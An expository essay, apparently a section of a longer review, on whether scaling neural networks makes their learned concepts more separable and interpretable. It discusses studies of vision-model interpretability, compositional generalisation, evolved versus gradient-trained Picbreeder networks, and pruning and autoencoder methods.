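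Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested how easily people could interpret units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Neither larger networks nor larger datasets made the units easier to interpret, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. The models also differed in architecture and training, so this was not a controlled test of size.

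A 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the human judgements with an automatic score and applied it to 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. More recent work by Dravid and colleagues may help reconcile these results with those for language models. It found that some neurons become more selective as models grow, while a growing number of others stay mixed.

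As the earlier example of rotated directions showed, results for single neurons can't settle whether concepts are independent.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

If a network handles colour and shape independently, it should recognise a red triangle even if it has seen only red squares and blue triangles. This ability is called compositional generalisation. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) measures it in vision models by controlling which combinations appear in the training data. Accuracy dropped by 27 to 95 percent on unseen combinations. Training on more combinations of each concept helped, even when the number of classes stayed the same.

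The models that generalised well had nearly linear and orthogonal representations. The benefit of linearity is easy to see if the activation for a coloured shape is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Then

h(red triangle) = h(red square) − h(blue square) + h(blue triangle),

so three familiar combinations determine the activation for an unseen one. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that with this structure, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough for perfect generalisation. These experiments varied the amount and diversity of data, so they can't show that larger networks acquire the structure more readily.

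*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves that, under standard training, a model that generalises to all combinations of concepts must represent each concept as a separate additive part, and the parts for different concepts must be orthogonal. The proof needs the condition on training because a linear readout can also recover concepts from overlapping directions, as in the earlier example of tense and sentiment.

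Existing vision models meet these requirements only partly. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of models that turn images into vectors, representations closer to this structure also generalised better to unseen combinations. The paper suggests that models may approach this structure as they grow. This prediction from the theorem assumes that larger models will generalise better, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

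In a small language experiment, Conklin trained transformers of three sizes to translate questions into database queries, using the same 100,000 examples, then tested them on familiar words in new combinations. Larger models were more accurate and separated bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) better, but separated individual tokens less well. Across ten runs of the middle-sized model, those that separated bigrams better tended to be more accurate on new combinations (correlation 0.65, p = 0.04). Ten runs is a small sample, though, and accuracy averaged only 7.6 percent, so even the runs with better separation mostly failed.

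### The same image from two different networks

A network can perform well without having separated its concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that produce the same picture in very different ways. The networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture is generated by a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, and each neuron's activations can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

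Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that draws a skull and converted it to a standard layered form without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's skull looked identical, but most of its neurons showed irregular patterns, and symmetry emerged only at the output.

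They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no clear meaning. The researchers published only a selection of examples but released the full set. They found similar differences for two other Picbreeder images and for trained networks that used only ReLUs.

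The paper calls the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled". Fractured means that separate mechanisms do the same job, such as drawing the two sides of the skull, and entangled means that changing one property also changes others that should be independent. The weight sweeps are evidence of causal entanglement, although they change weights instead of activations.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a rotation alone could explain the disorder by examining the principal components of the activations and moving the weights in random directions. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained network's did not, so the choice of axes is unlikely to explain the difference.

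### Would scale repair the problem?

Kumar and colleagues did not vary the size of their networks, so the argument about larger models rests on an analogy. They point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned one general method of addition, or it may have enough separate methods to cover every common case. Correct answers alone can't show which explanation is right, since the two skull networks also had the same output.

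On this view, scale could hide a fractured representation by extending the range of cases it handles. The model would then still fail where training data are sparse, including at the frontier of knowledge. Kumar and colleagues leave open the possibility that, with enough examples, a network might replace its separate methods with a general one. They also accept that the architecture of modern language models may already reduce the problem.

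The GPT example is weak evidence for fracture, because it consists of three attempts at each of two questions. GPT-3 could have had a single method for addition but misread one of the prompts. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4 also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because their training differed too. A better test would be to patch the activations of the part that performs the addition from one prompt into the other, to see whether the model uses the same mechanism for both.

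The skull is also an unusual task because an evolved network created the target picture, so a compact, well-organised solution was certain to exist. Many tasks may have no such solution, or the training data may not favour it. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about relying on pictures that people selected through evolution, and extends the experiments to other images.

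One study tested whether the architecture could help gradient descent find a better-organised solution. Its method repeatedly removes neurons whose activations closely resemble another neuron's in the same layer, then trains the network further. In one example, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343, and the remaining neurons showed more regular, often symmetrical patterns.

Do and colleagues slightly changed each weight left after pruning and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the intended object. The score is the share of weights for which it did. The new method scored above zero on all three Picbreeder images, while three other pruning methods scored zero on all of them, even with the same number of weights left. However, a weight also passes if changing it has no visible effect, so the score measures how robust the picture is as well as how separately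 the network controls its parts.

The most relevant result for scale comes from an experiment in which Do and colleagues varied only the depth of the network, adding or removing up to three layers. For each image, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell in shallower and deeper networks. More layers were therefore not always better, although this may not apply to language models, which learn many tasks at once and have a different architecture.

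Two researchers who proposed the original hypothesis co-wrote a second reply, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method adds an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the main network's activations. The main network must perform its task while keeping its activations easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. In a network trained this way to draw a butterfly, the neurons followed the picture's structure more closely than in a network trained without the autoencoder.

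Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on a two-layer transformer that learned division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise their training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. With the added autoencoder, the transformer reached 99 percent accuracy on new examples in about one-twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone, based on the median of eight runs for each method.

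The result weakens the argument that well-organised networks require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. It is weaker evidence about whether concepts become independent, because the butterfly comparison relies on visual inspection and faster learning could have other causes. It does suggest that changing the training objective can improve a network's organisation without increasing its size.

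Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and eventually many more, to see whether it learns a common rule for symmetry. Repeating the experiment at several network widths would test the effect of scale more directly. Extra width could make a common rule easier to learn, but it could also let the network keep a separate mechanism for every skull.
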